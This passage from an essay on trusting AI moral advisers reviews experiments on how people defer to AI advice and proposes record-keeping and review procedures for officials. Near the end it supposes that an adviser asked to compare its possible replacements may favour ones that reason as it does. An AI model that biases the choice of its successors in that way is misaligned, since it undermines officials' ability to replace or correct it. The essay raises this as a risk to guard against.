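Trust also depends on the kind of argument an adviser makes. Participants were wary of advisers, human or AI, who would directly sacrifice one person to save more. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* adds that they also trusted advisers less for putting the welfare of many strangers ahead of people closer to home. An adviser that puts trillions of flies ahead of local farmers could be distrusted for the same reason, whatever its record.

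Some of this reluctance may disappear when people see the advice. Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups and showed them dilemmas from The Ethicist. People who saw only the dilemmas said they would rather hear from an AI than a human expert 27.4 per cent of the time. Those who also read advice from both, labelled by source, chose the AI's as more useful 46.8 per cent of the time, and those who read it without labels did so 53.7 per cent of the time. The first group answered a different question from the other two, which may explain part of the increase from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent. The other two groups differed only in whether the advice was labelled, so comparing them gives better evidence of how much lower people rate advice because it comes from an AI.

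According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, Appiah, whose advice was compared with the AI's, attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". His explanation combines the approval and educated-opinion hypotheses.

People can be influenced by AI advice even when they distrust it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice. In four studies, Wolff (2026) found no meaningful difference between the influence of human and AI advice (*What Should (A)I Do?*). When a human and an AI disagreed, participants went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not by who gave it.

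An adviser's past performance may make little difference. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked 490 people to judge an everyday dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to your uncle for the $200 you agreed or to someone online for $300. The participants then asked an AI for advice on other problems. Half got sensible answers and half got absurd ones. For example, the AI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant to a participant who asked about teammates not doing their share.

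Finally, everyone saw competent advice on the original dilemma, recommending either the generous or the selfish option, and judged the dilemma again. Their judgements moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and whether the AI had previously been sensible or absurd made no detectable difference. Selfish and generous advice pushed judgements about 24 points apart if the AI had been sensible and about 29 if it had been absurd, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants had noticed the absurdity, because they rated that AI as much worse.

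Three exchanges provide much less evidence about an adviser than a record of 200 answers, and selling a laptop is a minor matter. Nobody judged the dilemma twice without advice in between, so some of the 18.5 points may come from people who would have changed their minds anyway. But the experiment gives officials little reason to assume they will automatically give an adviser the weight its record deserves.

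In another study, with 663 people, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons the AI gave for choosing the selfish option. Good reasons were about as persuasive as a bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma. A third group saw ridiculous reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price, and moved about seven points away from the recommendation. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal, so it needs confirming.

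They conclude that people defer to an answer if it "seems good enough", meaning that people look for obvious faults but don't weigh the reasons. Another possible explanation is that the good reasons may have added little that participants couldn't think of themselves, since anyone can see why $300 is better than $200. An argument about insects would contain more that was new to an official, so it might influence her more. But a bad argument about insects would be much harder to spot than one about sentient laptops.

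### A procedure for officials

These experiments suggest that officials should decide how much weight to give the advice before they see it. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down a view first.** Each official records her own answer, her confidence in it, and how reliable she thinks the adviser is on this kind of question. She then works out what she would do after each possible verdict. If she thinks the adviser is 52 per cent reliable and accepts the costs in the table, she will choose a pause whatever it says, so she should ask it only for reasons.
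2. **Ask for reasons before a verdict.** The officials ask for the best case on each side, the facts it relies on, and the moral premise that matters most to the conclusion. If they know something the adviser may have missed, they tell it without revealing which answer they favour, because the way people present a case can change a model's verdict.
3. **Find a second adviser if the first could change the decision and a mistake would be hard to undo.** Another language model has probably learned from much of the same text. A panel of citizens who have studied the evidence for several weekends, without seeing the AI's answer, would be more independent. If the two advisers are equally reliable and independent but disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and an official who started at 60 per cent should return to 60 per cent. She shouldn't just follow whichever sounds more helpful.
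4. **Keep a record.** It should include the version of the model, the exact question, the answer and reasons, each official's confidence before and after, the decision, and a date for reviewing it. The officials also note every time they override the adviser. If some of those questions later become checkable, they can find out whether overriding it has made them more accurate or less.
5. **Agree in advance when to withdraw trust.** Lange's four exceptions are a good start. The officials should also stop relying on the adviser if the developer replaces the model, if rewording a question reverses its verdict, or if its score on new checkable questions falls below a level they have set.

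A falling score gives the officials a stronger reason to withdraw trust than a high score gave them to grant it. An adviser can get checkable questions right without being morally competent, but one that often gets them wrong is unlikely to be reliable about insects. The officials can stop relying on its verdicts and still consider the reasons it gives.

### How early trust becomes entrenched

Officials may find it hard to withdraw trust from an adviser they have used for years. Lange, drawing on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, warns that people who let an authority replace their own reasons can get stuck in a community that trusts the wrong authority. Officials might notice when a human expert hesitates or contradicts themselves. But an AI that summarises the research, drafts the briefings and answers ministers' questions can leave out the same consideration every time and sound just as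 confident, and the omission may go unnoticed.

Testing the adviser every year won't necessarily help. Suppose the officials' original answers to the 200 questions are all correct, and the adviser gets 190 right and never changes. Each year, the officials adopt its answers to half of the questions on which they still disagree, only because they have come to trust it. They also mark a rival adviser that gets every question right. As the officials' answers change, the first adviser's score rises and the rival's falls, even though the rival is more accurate.

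| Year | Score of the adviser they use | Score of the perfect rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 200 |
| 2 | 195 | 195 |
| 3 | 197 or 198 | 192 or 193 |

By the third year, the worse adviser is ahead. The officials would think that it had improved and that they had been right to choose it.

Other departments may then adopt the adviser because this one did, although they have no evidence of their own. Staff learn to work with it, and companies build services around it. If officials ask it to compare possible replacements, it may favour those that reason as it does.

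The simplest precaution is to fix the answer key before anyone starts using the adviser, and to let only people who don't use it revise the key. They can change an answer only if they find a good argument against it without the adviser's help. Outsiders, including insect farmers and animal welfare campaigners, should be able to inspect the questions if they promise to keep them secret. The government could also give the adviser's contract a fixed end date and test the adviser against its rivals before renewing, while some officials still remember how to decide without it.
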